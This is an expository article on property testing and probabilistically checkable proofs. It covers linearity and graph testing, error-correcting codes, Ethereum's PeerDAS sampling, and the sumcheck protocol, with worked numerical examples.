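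The proof finds the nearby linear function by majority. In a linear table, f(x + y) − f(y) equals f(x) for every y. For each x, let φ(x) be the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. Two random choices y₁ and y₂ give the same value if

f(x + y₁) + f(y₂) = f(x + y₂) + f(y₁).

Each side should equal f(x + y₁ + y₂) and fails to with probability δ, so the two choices agree with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When δ is below 2/9, this probability is more than 5/9, which is possible only if more than two thirds of all choices of y give the same value.

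Now take any x and z. For a random y, each of these equations fails with probability below 1/3:

- φ(x) = f(y) − f(y − x)
- φ(z) = f(y + z) − f(y)
- φ(x + z) = f(y + z) − f(y − x)

The three probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one y satisfies all three equations. Adding the first two gives the third, so φ(x) + φ(z) = φ(x + z), and φ is linear. Wherever f and φ differ, at least half the choices of y make the test fail, so f and φ differ on at most a fraction 2δ of the entries. Proving the sharper bound of δ/2 takes more work.

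The same majority vote lets a verifier recover correct values from a damaged table, a process called *self-correction*. Suppose the correct table for three-bit strings gives the sum of the first and third bits modulo 2, but one of its eight entries is wrong: f(101) is 1 instead of 0. To recover the right value, the verifier picks a random y, say 011, and looks up f(101 + 011) = f(110) and f(011). Both are 1, so their difference is 0, the correct value. Six of the eight choices of y give the right answer, so repeating with fresh choices and taking the majority makes an error very unlikely.

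Each of the two lookups is at a random position, even though the verifier wants the value at a particular one, so a producer gains nothing by corrupting only that entry. This is one reason the linearity test became a component of probabilistically checkable proofs.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of n points, or *vertices*, with *edges* between some pairs of them. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron represented a graph as a table of n² entries that records which pairs have an edge. A graph is then ε-far from a property if about εn² entries would have to change to give it that property.

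Suppose a graph's vertices are employees and its edges are conflicts of interest. The graph is *bipartite* if a manager can divide the employees into two teams with no conflict inside either team. To test this, the verifier picks random vertices, queries every pair of them and accepts if the graph they form is bipartite. According to Goldreich, about 1/ε² vertices are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the full graph's size.

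To rule out all 2^n ways of dividing n vertices into two teams, the proof only has to consider the divisions of a small part of the sample. It splits the sample into a small set U and a larger set S. With high probability, nearly every vertex that has many edges has a neighbour in U. Neighbours must be on opposite teams, so a division of U determines the teams of most of these vertices. If the graph is ε-far from bipartite, each resulting arrangement leaves many edges inside a team, and S is large enough to contain one of them. The proof repeats this for every division of U, and the number of divisions does not depend on n.

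A similar test works for *3-colourability*, which allows three teams instead of two. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. The tester avoids this difficulty by solving the problem exactly only on its small sample.

A verifier can test whether a graph is free of triangles by drawing random triples of vertices and rejecting if it finds a triple with an edge between each pair. This works only if a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free has many triangles. Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved this in the *triangle removal lemma*, which states that such a graph on n vertices has at least δn³ triangles, where δ depends on ε but not on n. A number of triples proportional to 1/δ is therefore enough.

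The original proof uses Szemerédi's *regularity lemma*, which lets one divide the vertices of any graph into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look almost random. One then deletes the edges inside parts, between pairs whose edges do not look random, and between pairs with few edges. This removes fewer than εn² edges, so a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free still has a triangle. The three parts that contain its corners have many random-looking edges between them, so they must contain many more triangles.

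The bound on the number of parts is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is a power of 1/ε. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. The resulting number of queries does not depend on n, but for any graph that could exist in practice, reading the whole table would take fewer queries.

Jacob Fox later reduced the height of the tower to a multiple of log(1/ε). A triangle is the smallest interesting case of a *clique*, a group of vertices with an edge between every pair. For cliques, *Minimum-degree thresholds beyond bounded colourability* (2026) still gives a tower of this kind as the general upper bound. Ruzsa and Szemerédi proved a lower bound by showing that 1/δ grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε, and *An improved construction for the triangle removal lemma* (2025) doubles the constant in the exponent of the best such bound. The gap between the upper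 and lower bounds is still enormous, so the test may need far fewer queries than the upper bound allows.

These tests also suit only *dense* graphs, in which a sizeable fraction of all possible edges are present. A network of a million people with ten contacts each fills about 0.001 per cent of its table. It is therefore so close to a graph with no edges, which is both bipartite and triangle-free, that a tester with ε at 1 per cent may accept it whatever its structure. For such networks, theorists list each vertex's neighbours and measure distance as a fraction of the edges the lists can hold. A sparse network can then be far from bipartite, but Goldreich reports that testing bipartiteness takes about √n queries instead of a constant number.

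### Limits

The factor 1/ε is unavoidable even in the simplest cases. Suppose the only valid string is all 1s. Divide it into 1/ε equal blocks and change one block, chosen at random, to 0s. The new string is ε-far from valid, but q queries hit the changed block with probability at most qε. The argument about single errors then applies to blocks, so even a tester with two-sided error needs at least 1/(3ε) queries.

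Other properties require reading a fixed fraction of the whole artifact, even when they consist of small local rules. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005) proved this in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*. A *3CNF formula* is a list of rules about at most three bits each, such as "bit 4 is 1, or bit 9 is 0, or bit 17 is 1". Three bits are enough to prove that a string breaks the formula, but for some formulas, any tester needs a number of queries proportional to the string's length n, even if it only has to reject strings that are far from satisfying the formula. With rules about two bits each, about √n queries are always enough.

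The hard cases come from random *low-density parity-check codes*. Such a code consists of the n-bit strings that obey a set of random rules, somewhat fewer than n, each requiring a small set of bits to contain an even number of 1s. A string that breaks just one rule still differs from every valid string in a constant fraction of its bits. Flipping a bit to repair that rule breaks the other rules that include the bit, and repairing those takes more flips.

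The verifier now has to find one broken rule among a number proportional to n. Checking rules one at a time would mean checking a large share of them. Adding rules together to check many at once doesn't help in a random system, because the sum of any large set of rules still involves a large share of the bits. The sum is also a valid rule, and breaking exactly one of the original rules breaks it, but a few queries could check it only if enough bits appeared in two rules and cancelled out to make it short. Ben-Sasson and colleagues also proved that for properties made of parity rules, neither adaptive queries nor two-sided error helps.

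Raskhodnikova points out that how hard a property is to test has little to do with how hard it is to check exactly. Deciding whether a 3CNF formula has a solution is NP-complete, but testing this is easy if distance is the share of clauses that must be removed to make the formula satisfiable. Checking whether a given string satisfies a fixed formula is easy if you read the whole string, but can be as hard as possible to test.

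A prover can sometimes remove this obstacle by supplying a proof that the verifier can query alongside the artifact. In *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications*, Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues (2019) constructed properties that need a number of queries proportional to n without such a proof, but only a constant number with one. The proof is only slightly longer than the artifact.

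### Distance for programs and reports

A tester's verdict is useful only if the distance measure behind it is meaningful. Ergün and colleagues give the example of testing whether a graph is *not* bipartite. Adding one triangle makes any graph non-bipartite, so every large graph is close to having the property. A tester can therefore accept every graph without making a query and still meet the definition.

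"This program is correct" has the same problem if distance is the share of lines that would have to change. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, but the same job can be done in 999. Replacing the first 1,000 lines with the shorter program and an instruction to stop would make the whole program correct, however bad the rest was. Every program of this length is therefore within 1 per cent of a correct one, so a tester with ε above 1 per cent may accept them all.

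It makes more sense to measure a program's distance from correctness by its behaviour, as Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld did. The artifact is then the table of the program's outputs, a query is one run, and the distance is the fraction of inputs that give a wrong output. This works well for a program that should compute a linear function, because the user can test it and then correct its occasional errors. But most programs do not have this simple structure. A login routine that also accepts one secret 64-bit password is wrong on only one input in 18 billion billion, but an attacker who knows the password will use it.

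A report's accuracy depends on its sources as well as its text, so a tester would have to query both, as the sorting checker queries both input and output. Even then, the fraction of false claims can be a poor measure of distance from accuracy. By that measure, a medical report with 499 true claims and a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten would be close to accurate.

Goldreich gives two cases in which being close to the property is enough. In the first, the owner of a design can modify it later, with work proportional to the number of changes, and the tester rejects the designs that would need too much work to fix. In the second, the tester runs before a full check, which saves most of the work if artifacts are usually either good or very bad. Neither case covers the wrong dose if a patient takes it before anyone reads the whole report.

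Goldreich's general definition allows some positions to carry more weight than others, which helps a little. If the claim about the dose carries a tenth of the total weight, and the verifier draws claims in proportion to their weight, about 30 draws will include it with 95 per cent probability. But the verifier has to know in advance which claims matter most, and a report's conclusion may depend on a figure in a footnote.

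## How does an error-correcting format make a small defect visible?

Sampling is bad at finding a single wrong figure in a report, but an error-correcting code can make each symbol of the report affect most of the encoded string. If two versions of the report differ in one figure, their encodings differ in most places, so comparing the encodings at a few random positions is enough to tell them apart.

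### A small Reed–Solomon code

In 1960, Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon published one of the most widely used error-correcting codes. DVD players use a version of it to read scratched discs. The encoder turns a message into a polynomial, an expression such as 3 + x + 4x². The *degree* of a polynomial is its highest power of x.

All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 4 × 5 is 9. When the modulus is prime, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. This fails modulo 10, where 2 × 5 is 0.

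Take the message 3, 8, 10. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 3 has these values at x = 0, 1 and 2, namely 3 + x + 4x². The codeword lists its values at all eleven numbers from 0 to 10. If someone changes the last message symbol from 10 to 9, the polynomial becomes 3 + 7x + 9x², and the codeword changes as follows:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
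| Message 3, 8, 10 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Message 3, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The codeword starts with the three message symbols, followed by eight redundant ones. Changing one message symbol also changed all eight redundant symbols, so nine of the eleven codeword symbols differ.

If two different polynomials have degree below d, their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree below d, and it is zero wherever the two agree. The difference can be divided by x − r for each such point r, and each division lowers its degree by one, so there are at most d − 1 such points. Any two different messages therefore have length-n codewords that differ in at least n − d + 1 positions.

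Suppose two offices hold copies of a million-symbol contract that differ in one symbol. If the offices compare 20 random positions, they find the difference about once in 50,000 attempts. If each office first encodes its copy as two million symbols, using arithmetic modulo a prime above two million, the encoded copies differ in more than half their positions. Twenty comparisons then miss the difference less than once in a million attempts.

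### Distance and rate

The *rate* of a code is the message length divided by the codeword length. Its *distance* is the smallest fraction of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. The small example has rate 3/11 and distance 9/11, and the contract code has rate 1/2 and distance just over 1/2.

A higher rate means less redundancy, but it lowers the greatest possible distance. If message and codeword use the same symbols, there are more messages of d symbols than ways to fill d − 1 positions. Two codewords must therefore agree on their first d − 1 positions, so they differ in at most n − d + 1 of the n positions. Reed–Solomon codes reach this limit, so no code of the same length and rate has a greater distance.

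Distance also determines how much damage a reader can repair. Any d correct values determine the polynomial, so a reader who knows which values are missing can recover it even if all the others are gone. If some symbols are wrong, the reader can still identify the right codeword as long as fewer than half the distance are wrong, because no string is that close to two codewords. In the small example, a reader can rebuild everything from any three correct symbols, or correct up to four wrong ones.

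Repairing even one symbol of a Reed–Solomon codeword takes at least d queries. Babai and colleagues built a code that lengthens the message only slightly and allows much faster repair. Even if up to 10 per cent of the string is wrong, a reader can recover any bit in a number of steps that grows as a power of log n.

### Recognising a codeword

Each office in the example did its own encoding. A verifier who receives a string from an untrusted producer must also check that the string is close to a codeword, because the distance bound does not apply to arbitrary strings.

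The Reed–Solomon format alone offers no quick way to check whether a string is a valid codeword. Some polynomial of degree below d fits any d values at any d positions, so a verifier must read more than d symbols, the length of the original message, before it can detect an error.

A code is *locally testable* if it has a property tester that reads at most q symbols, always accepts a codeword, and rejects any other string w with probability at least κ times the fraction of positions in which w differs from the nearest codeword. The numbers q and κ must not depend on n. Repeating the test about 3/(κε) times gives a verifier 95 per cent confidence of catching a string that is ε-far from the code.

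The tables of linear functions form such a code, because the linearity test needs only three queries. But a message of m bits becomes a table of 2^m entries, which is practical only for very short messages. Later codes, many of which came from work on probabilistically checkable proofs, were much shorter. By the 2000s, theorists could keep both the distance and the number of queries constant, but the rate fell towards zero as the codeword grew. Other codes had a constant rate but needed more queries for longer codewords. Random codes have good rate and distance, but testing them takes a number of queries proportional to n, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed for random parity-check codes.

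Spielman (1995), in *Computationally Efficient Error-Correcting Codes and Holographic Proofs*, suggested a practical use for a code with all three properties. A receiver could read a few bits of a damaged message, estimate whether decoding would succeed, and if not, request the message again instead of trying to decode it. Nobody knew at the time whether such a code existed, and some experts believed that a low rate was unavoidable.

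Dinur, Evra and colleagues (2021) settled the question in *Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality*. For every rate below 1, they constructed codes with constant distance that are testable with a constant number of queries. Pavel Panteleev and Gleb Kalachev independently announced such codes with rates up to 1/2, along with a solution to a related problem about quantum codes.

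The construction of Dinur and colleagues starts from a finite group, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, and two small subsets of it, A and B. Multiplying an element g on the left by a member a of A gives ag, and multiplying it on the right by a member b of B gives gb. Doing both, in either order, gives agb, so g, ag, agb and gb form the corners of a square. A codeword places one bit on each square. The squares that meet at g form a table with a row for each member of A and a column for each member of B, and the bits in each row and each column must form a codeword of a small fixed code.

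The tester picks a random g, reads its table and accepts if all the rows and columns are valid. The table's size does not depend on the codeword's length.

Each square belongs to several tables, so the rules overlap. The rules depend heavily on one another, unlike those of a random parity-check code, and the squares connect every part of the codeword well with the rest. A string that is far from every codeword therefore breaks the rules in many tables. The proof shows that q and κ are constant, but their values may not be practical.

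### Data availability sampling on Ethereum

A verifier can skip testing the format if the producer's commitment already rules out badly formed strings. The blockchain Ethereum works this way. Thousands of computers called *nodes* maintain its public ledger. Services called *rollups* process transactions elsewhere and post their data to Ethereum in packages called *blobs*. Other people need this data to work out the rollup's current state, so the nodes have to make sure that the producer of each block has published all of it.

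Every Ethereum node used to download every blob. The Fusaka upgrade changed this by introducing *PeerDAS* (peer data availability sampling). The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled the upgrade for 3 December 2025, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) confirmed the change two months later.

A blob holds 4,096 numbers of 32 bytes each. According to Wagner and Zapico's *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*, these numbers define a polynomial of degree below 4,096. The encoder evaluates it at 8,192 points, which doubles the size of the data and gives a rate of 1/2. It then cuts these values into 128 cells of 64 and stacks the encoded blobs of a block as the rows of a table. A *column* consists of the cells at the same position in every row. Any 64 columns contain 4,096 values from each blob, enough to reconstruct every blob.

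Each node downloads at least eight columns, a sixteenth of the encoded data. An ordinary node stores four and checks that it can obtain another four, according to the software company Consensys's documentation. Nodes that run *validators*, the participants who deposit Ethereum's currency, ether, and vote on blocks, have to store more. Ethereum's *Fulu -- Honest Validator* requires eight columns, or one for every 32 ether deposited if that is more, so a node with 4,096 ether stores all 128. The minimum was still eight in July 2026, according to the company Ethernal. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* that the next major upgrade had no launch date in late October.

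Without the redundant half, a dishonest producer could withhold just one of 64 columns, and a node that sampled eight would fail to notice 87.5 per cent of the time. With it, the producer must withhold at least 65 of the 128 to prevent reconstruction. The probability that eight random columns are all among the other 63 is

63/128 × 62/127 × … × 56/121 ≈ 0.0027,

or about one in 370.

This figure holds only if the producer is not targeting that particular node. A node's columns follow from its public identifier, so a producer can look them up, publish those eight and withhold 65 others, which fools that node every time. The protection comes from having many nodes, because a producer must publish more columns to pass more nodes' checks, and these columns are soon enough to reconstruct the data.

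Benedikt and Francesco, in *Revisiting Secure DAS in One and Two Dimensions*, give a bound that allows for a producer who sees every node's choices first. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If there are N nodes and each samples eight columns, the probability that the producer can fool any F of them is at most

C(N, F) × C(128, 63) × 2^(−8F).

The first factor counts the groups of nodes that the producer could target, and the second counts the sets of 63 columns it could publish. The last factor bounds the chance that all the samples of one such group fall within one such set. For 500 of 10,000 nodes, the bound is below 2^(−1000). Seven columns per node would be enough to keep it below 2^(−30), the target that Benedikt and Francesco set. For 100 nodes, however, the bound is above 1 and gives no guarantee. Ethereum can tolerate a few fooled nodes, since they count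 as extra dishonest participants in a voting system that still works when almost a third of participants are dishonest.

The bound also assumes that the columns come from valid codewords, which the commitment is meant to ensure. Every node downloads a short commitment to each blob, and each cell arrives with a 48-byte proof that its values match the committed polynomial at that cell's position. The producer cannot make such proofs for values that do not all lie on one polynomial of degree below 4,096. Wagner and Zapico proved this for a 2024 version of the design, under cryptographic assumptions and for a restricted class of attackers.

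Computing the proofs takes a lot of computation, but it lets each node read much less data. *EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) has the sender of each blob compute the proofs, so that the block producer does not have to do it for many blobs at once. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) scheduled increases in the limit from 9 blobs per block to 15, and then to 21 on 7 January 2026. A full block of 21 blobs holds about 2.7 MB of original data, and a node with eight columns downloads the equivalent of an eighth of that.

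Ethereum's developers plan to add redundancy to the columns as well as the rows, and to let nodes sample single cells. Nodes could then repair one row or column without collecting half the data. But a producer could block full reconstruction by withholding just over a quarter of the cells, so each sample would be less likely to find a gap. For 128 blobs, Benedikt and Francesco calculate that a node would need 140 cells instead of seven columns, but would download only 287 KB instead of 1,834 KB. Keeping the present scheme and making the cells an eighth of the size would reduce the download almost as much, to 304 KB.

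### Valid format and true content

A false report has a valid encoding, just as a true one does. If the message 3, 8, 10 should have been 3, 8, 9, its codeword is still valid, and no test of the format can reveal the mistake. Likewise, Ethereum's nodes would accept a blob of random numbers or invented transactions if its columns were available, so a rollup needs a separate proof that its transactions are correct.

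Encoding also takes time at least proportional to the length of the message, because every message symbol affects the codeword and the encoder must read them all. Spielman constructed the first codes with constant rate and relative distance that can be both encoded and decoded in linear time. A verifier who encodes an artifact to check it once saves no reading. The format saves reading when the producer does the encoding, or when many verifiers share one codeword.

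A verifier who did not do the encoding needs evidence that the codeword matches the artifact people will use. Suppose a firm publishes a valid encoding of its true accounts but sends investors a plain copy with one figure changed. An investor who compares random positions in the plain copy with the message part of the codeword will almost certainly miss the change, because the plain copy has no redundancy.

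The investor can discard the plain copy and decode the accounts from the codeword, as Ethereum's users do when they rebuild blobs from columns. To check the plain copy instead, a computer has to read all of it, calculate 20 random symbols of its codeword and compare them with the published ones. At rate 1/2, this check misses a changed figure less than once in a million attempts, provided the firm published the codeword before the investor drew the positions. Ryan and colleagues require any Ethereum node that receives a whole blob from its sender to do a stricter check, computing the redundant half itself and verifying the proofs for all 128 cells.

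## How does a probabilistically checkable proof work?

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, combines a proof with an error-correcting code. The code alone cannot show that a statement is true, because a string in a valid format can still have false content. With a PCP, if the statement is false, anything the prover writes will contain so many contradictions that a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen bits will probably find one.

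Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora with Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved the central result in the early 1990s. In symbols, their *PCP theorem* is

NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)),

where n is the length of the statement and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of".

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a conventional proof in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Colouring a map with three colours is one example, because a finished colouring proves that three colours are enough. Finding a formal proof of a theorem is another, if the proof's length is suitably limited.

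For a statement of length n, the verifier tosses O(log n) coins to decide where to look in the proof, then reads O(1) bits, a fixed number that doesn't depend on n. If the statement is true, some proof makes the verifier accept every time. If it is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover has written. Repeating the check twenty times independently reduces this error to below one in a million, and the number of bits read is still constant.

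The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof short. With 3 log₂ n tosses, for example, there are n³ possible outcomes. Each outcome sends the verifier to a constant number of positions, so the proof needs only a constant multiple of n³ bits. The limit also makes one half of the theorem easy to prove. A computer that has the whole proof can try every outcome, so anything with such a PCP also has a conventional proof. The other half, that every problem in NP has such PCPs, is hard to prove.

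The theorem limits only how much of the proof the verifier reads. The verifier still reads the whole statement, and its computing time may grow as a power of n.

*The PCP Theorem* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) gives the parameters of two of the weaker results that preceded the theorem. The 1991 construction of Babai and colleagues leads to a verifier that tosses O(log n) coins and reads about (log n)³ bits. A construction by Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy uses about log n × log log n coins and about as many bits.

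### From a computation to small constraints

To build a PCP, the prover first turns a conventional proof into a record of the computation that checks it. A circuit of simple gates can check any conventional proof that a computer can, and the record lists every bit that enters or leaves a gate. Each gate imposes a *constraint* on about three bits, such as "bit 9 is 1 exactly when bits 4 and 7 are both 1". One more constraint requires the final bit to be 1, for "accept". A record that satisfies every constraint exists if and only if the statement is true.

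For a program with a large memory, a record that lists the whole memory at every step would be far longer than the computation. Babai and colleagues instead record only the processor's state at each step and the time when the program last used the memory cell it is now reading. They then compare two copies of this record, one sorted by time and the other by time of last use. If the program reads a value that differs from the one it last stored, the comparison reveals the contradiction between the two entries. The record is then only slightly longer than the number of steps.

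The prover has to rewrite the record so that one broken constraint affects a large share of the proof. Otherwise, a prover with a false statement could run the circuit honestly on any input, get a final 0, and write 1 instead. Only one constraint would fail, and a small random sample of the constraints would almost certainly miss it. Always checking the last gate would not help, because the prover could put the false step earlier.

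### A complete proof for quadratic equations

The simplest complete PCP uses the tables of linear functions from the linearity test, which make up the *Hadamard code*. This PCP is far too long to use on its own, but it shows how the parts of a PCP fit together, and shorter PCPs use it as a component.

All arithmetic here is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. An AND gate with inputs a and b gives the equation c = ab, and a NOT gate gives c = 1 + a. The circuit becomes a system of *quadratic* equations, in which each term multiplies at most two unknowns. *Notes on Complexity Theory* explains that linear equations would not be enough, because a computer can solve them quickly and every problem in NP could then be solved quickly too.

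Take a circuit with two gates. The first outputs c, which is 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The second outputs 1 if a and c are both 1. The statement is that some input makes the circuit output 1, which means that these equations have a solution:

- ab + c = 1
- ac = 1

The only solution is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The prover encodes it in two tables:

- Table f has an entry for every set of unknowns, giving the sum of their values. For example, f({a, c}) = 1 + 1 = 0. Three unknowns give 8 entries.
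- Table g has an entry for every set of ordered pairs of unknowns, giving the sum of their products. Three unknowns make 9 pairs, so g has 512 entries.

A bit times itself is the same bit, so ab + c is the entry g({(a, b), (c, c)}). A single entry of g therefore gives the left side of any equation, or of any sum of equations, however many terms it has.

The verifier first runs the linearity test on both tables, adding two sets by keeping the members that belong to exactly one of them. A table that is more than 1 per cent from linear fails each round with probability at least 2 per cent. If f is close to linear, it is close to the table of some assignment u, which gives each unknown i a value uᵢ. If g is close to linear, it is close to a table built from some n² bits wᵢⱼ, one for each pair of unknowns.

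The next test is whether each wᵢⱼ is really the product uᵢuⱼ. The verifier picks two random sets of unknowns, X and Y, and forms X × Y, the set of all pairs with the first member in X and the second in Y. It then checks that

f(X) · f(Y) = g(X × Y).

If every wᵢⱼ equals uᵢuⱼ, multiplying out the left side gives the right side. Otherwise, the matrix D of differences wᵢⱼ − uᵢuⱼ is not all zeros, and the check fails exactly when the entries of D in rows X and columns Y add up to 1. The columns in Y add up to a non-zero column with probability at least 1/2, as in Freivalds' test. When they do, the random rows in X pick out an odd number of that column's 1s with probability 1/2. Each round therefore detects the mismatch with probability at least 1/4.

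Finally, the verifier tests whether u satisfies the equations. It checks a random combination of them, because checking a single random equation would be no better than checking a random gate. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations that came up heads, and looks up the left side of the sum in g. If u breaks just one equation among a million, the sum is wrong whenever it includes that equation, which is half the time. If u breaks several, the chance is still exactly 1/2, because the coin for any one of them decides whether the sum is right.

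The last two tests use particular entries of g. In a large system, these are a tiny share of the table, so a prover could falsify them all and still be very likely to pass the linearity test. The verifier therefore reads them by self-correction, adding g(X × Y + R) to g(R) for a random set of pairs R. If g differs from a linear function in at most 1 per cent of its entries, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time.

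Now suppose the prover claims that the circuit can output 1 when b = 1. This adds the equation b = 1, and the system no longer has a solution. If the prover writes honest tables for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, only the new equation fails, and the test of random sums catches it half the time. The prover could pass this test by writing f for a = b = c = 1 and a table g in which every product is 1 except the one for the pair (a, b). All three equations hold in g. But the two tables disagree whenever X contains a and Y contains b, which happens with probability 1/4.

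A false statement leaves the prover only these ways to cheat:

| Cheat | Chance of catching it in one round | Rounds for 95 per cent | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| f or g is more than 1 per cent from linear | at least 2 per cent | 150 for each table | 900 |
| g does not hold the products of f's values | at least 21 per cent | 13 | 52 |
| The values break an equation | at least 48 per cent | 5 | 10 |

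The figures of 21 and 48 per cent are 1/4 and 1/2, reduced to allow for damaged entries. Reading 962 bits in total is enough to reject any false statement with probability at least 95 per cent, however large the circuit.

But the proof has 2^n + 2^(n²) bits for n unknowns, which at n = 20 is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Even naming a position in g takes n² bits. Harsha and Cotter's lecture notes *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]* give the number of coin tosses as O(n²), compared with O(log n) in the PCP theorem.

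### Shorter tables from polynomials

A Reed–Solomon codeword is much shorter than a Hadamard table, but a verifier must read more symbols than the original message contains to detect an error. Codes built from polynomials in several variables are a compromise between the two.

Suppose the record has a million values. The prover arranges them in a cube with 100 positions along each side and finds a polynomial in three variables, with degree at most 99 in each, that takes each value at its position. Working modulo the prime 1,009, the prover writes down the polynomial's value at all 1,009³ points, which gives about a billion entries. This larger table is the *low-degree extension* of the record.

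Along any straight line through the table, the entries follow a polynomial in one variable of degree at most 3 × 99 = 297, so the verifier can test a line by reading about 300 entries instead of a million. If the prover used six variables and a grid with ten positions along each side, the degree along a line would be at most 54 and the verifier could read fewer entries, but the table would have about a billion billion of them.

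The prover can save the verifier some lookups by also writing out the polynomial for every line. The verifier then picks a random line and a random point on it, and compares the line's polynomial with the table at that point. Passing this *low-degree test* repeatedly is good evidence that the table is close to a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/1,009 of the points, so the tables of different low-degree polynomials are far apart.

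The verifier must still check whether the record satisfies every constraint. The prover can write the constraints as a polynomial expression in the extended table that is zero at each grid point where a constraint holds. Babai and colleagues square this expression and sum it over the whole grid. They use rational numbers, whose squares cannot cancel, so the sum is zero only if every constraint holds. The verifier must then check a sum with a huge number of terms.

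### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had already invented a way to do this, called the *sumcheck protocol*. As an example, take

h(x, y, z) = 2x + xy + 3yz

modulo 101, and suppose the prover claims that its eight values, with each variable 0 or 1, add up to 16. In each round, the prover states what the sum looks like when one more variable is left open. The verifier checks this against the previous claim and replaces the variable with a random number.

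| Round | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random choice | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x + 3 | 3 + 13 = 16 | x = 5 | 53 |
| 2 | 13y + 20 | 20 + 33 = 53 | y = 7 | 111 = 10 |
| 3 | 21z + 45 | 45 + 66 = 111 = 10 | z = 4 | 129 = 28 |

In the first round, 10x + 3 is the sum of h over the four choices of y and z. The values of 10x + 3 at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total. The verifier then picks x = 5, and the prover has to show that the four remaining terms add up to 53. After three rounds, no sum is left. The verifier computes h(5, 7, 4) itself, gets 28, and accepts.

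Suppose the prover claims a total of 17 instead. The true polynomial for the first round adds up to 16, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 11x + 3. At x = 5 this gives 58, but the true value is 53, so the prover has to defend another false claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one of the 101 random choices can turn a false claim into a true one. Over the three rounds, the probability that the false total is accepted is therefore at most 3/101.

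If the polynomial h has m variables and degree at most d in each, and the arithmetic is modulo p, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most md/p. The verifier checks m short polynomials and computes one value of h, although the sum has at least 2^m terms.

The prover must finish a written proof before the verifier makes its random choices, so it writes down a polynomial for every combination of choices the verifier might have made by each round. In the example, the prover writes one polynomial for the first round, 101 for the second and 10,201 for the third. The verifier reads one from each list. In a PCP, the verifier gets the value it needs at the end from a few entries of the extended record, which the low-degree test has already shown to be close to a polynomial.

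### The 1991 result and what it certifies

Babai and colleagues built their *transparent proofs* from these parts. For any ε > 0, a computer can rewrite a formal proof P of length |P| in time |P|^(1+ε), and a verifier can then check the rewritten proof in time (log |P|)^(O(1/ε)). A smaller ε requires a grid with longer sides and fewer variables. This makes the table shorter but raises the polynomial's degree, so the verifier has to read more.

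The trade-off can be severe. Suppose the hidden constant in O(1/ε) were 1 and P had a billion symbols. At ε = 1/2, rewriting would take about 30 trillion steps and checking about 900. At ε = 1/10, rewriting would take only about 8 billion steps, but checking would take 30¹⁰, or about 600 trillion, which is much slower than reading the original proof.

The verifier in the PCP theorem reads the whole statement, but the one designed by Babai and colleagues does not have time to. When the proof is about a computation, the statement may be "this program turns this input into this output", with an input and output of many gigabytes. They therefore require the statement to be encoded with an error-correcting code, so that a prover cannot pass off a proof about a slightly different input or output.

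Suppose the verifier accepts with probability above 1 per cent. Then the string it was given as the statement is within 1 per cent of the encoding of exactly one statement, and that statement has a valid proof. The written proof may still contain errors, but a reader can correct any symbol by looking at a few others.

Acceptance does not show that the encoded statement is the one the reader cares about. A prover that does the encoding can encode a different statement and prove that one, so the reader, or somebody the reader trusts, has to encode the plain statement. The plain statement can also be wrong. Babai and colleagues note that their verifier checks the computation the user specified, which may not be the one the user needed. For example, a proof that an accounting program ran correctly does not show that the ledger matches the bank balance if the program never compares them.

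Babai and colleagues expect a fully self-contained theorem to be long even in mathematics, because it includes its definitions and the axioms it relies on. Somebody still has to read those definitions, because a valid proof about the wrong definition would pass the check just as easily.

### PCPs of proximity

A *PCP of proximity* lets the verifier check an artifact in its ordinary form, without encoding it, by querying both the artifact and a proof about it. If the artifact has the required property, some proof makes the verifier always accept. If the artifact is ε-far from the property, the verifier rejects with at least some fixed probability, whatever the proof contains. According to *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (Gur, Minzer and colleagues, 2025), two research groups introduced the idea in the early 2000s, one of them under the name *assignment testers*.

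The guarantee is the same as a property tester's, but the proof lets the verifier check any property that a computer can check efficiently. The verifier can still miss a single wrong symbol in the artifact, because its limited number of queries has to cover both the artifact and the proof.

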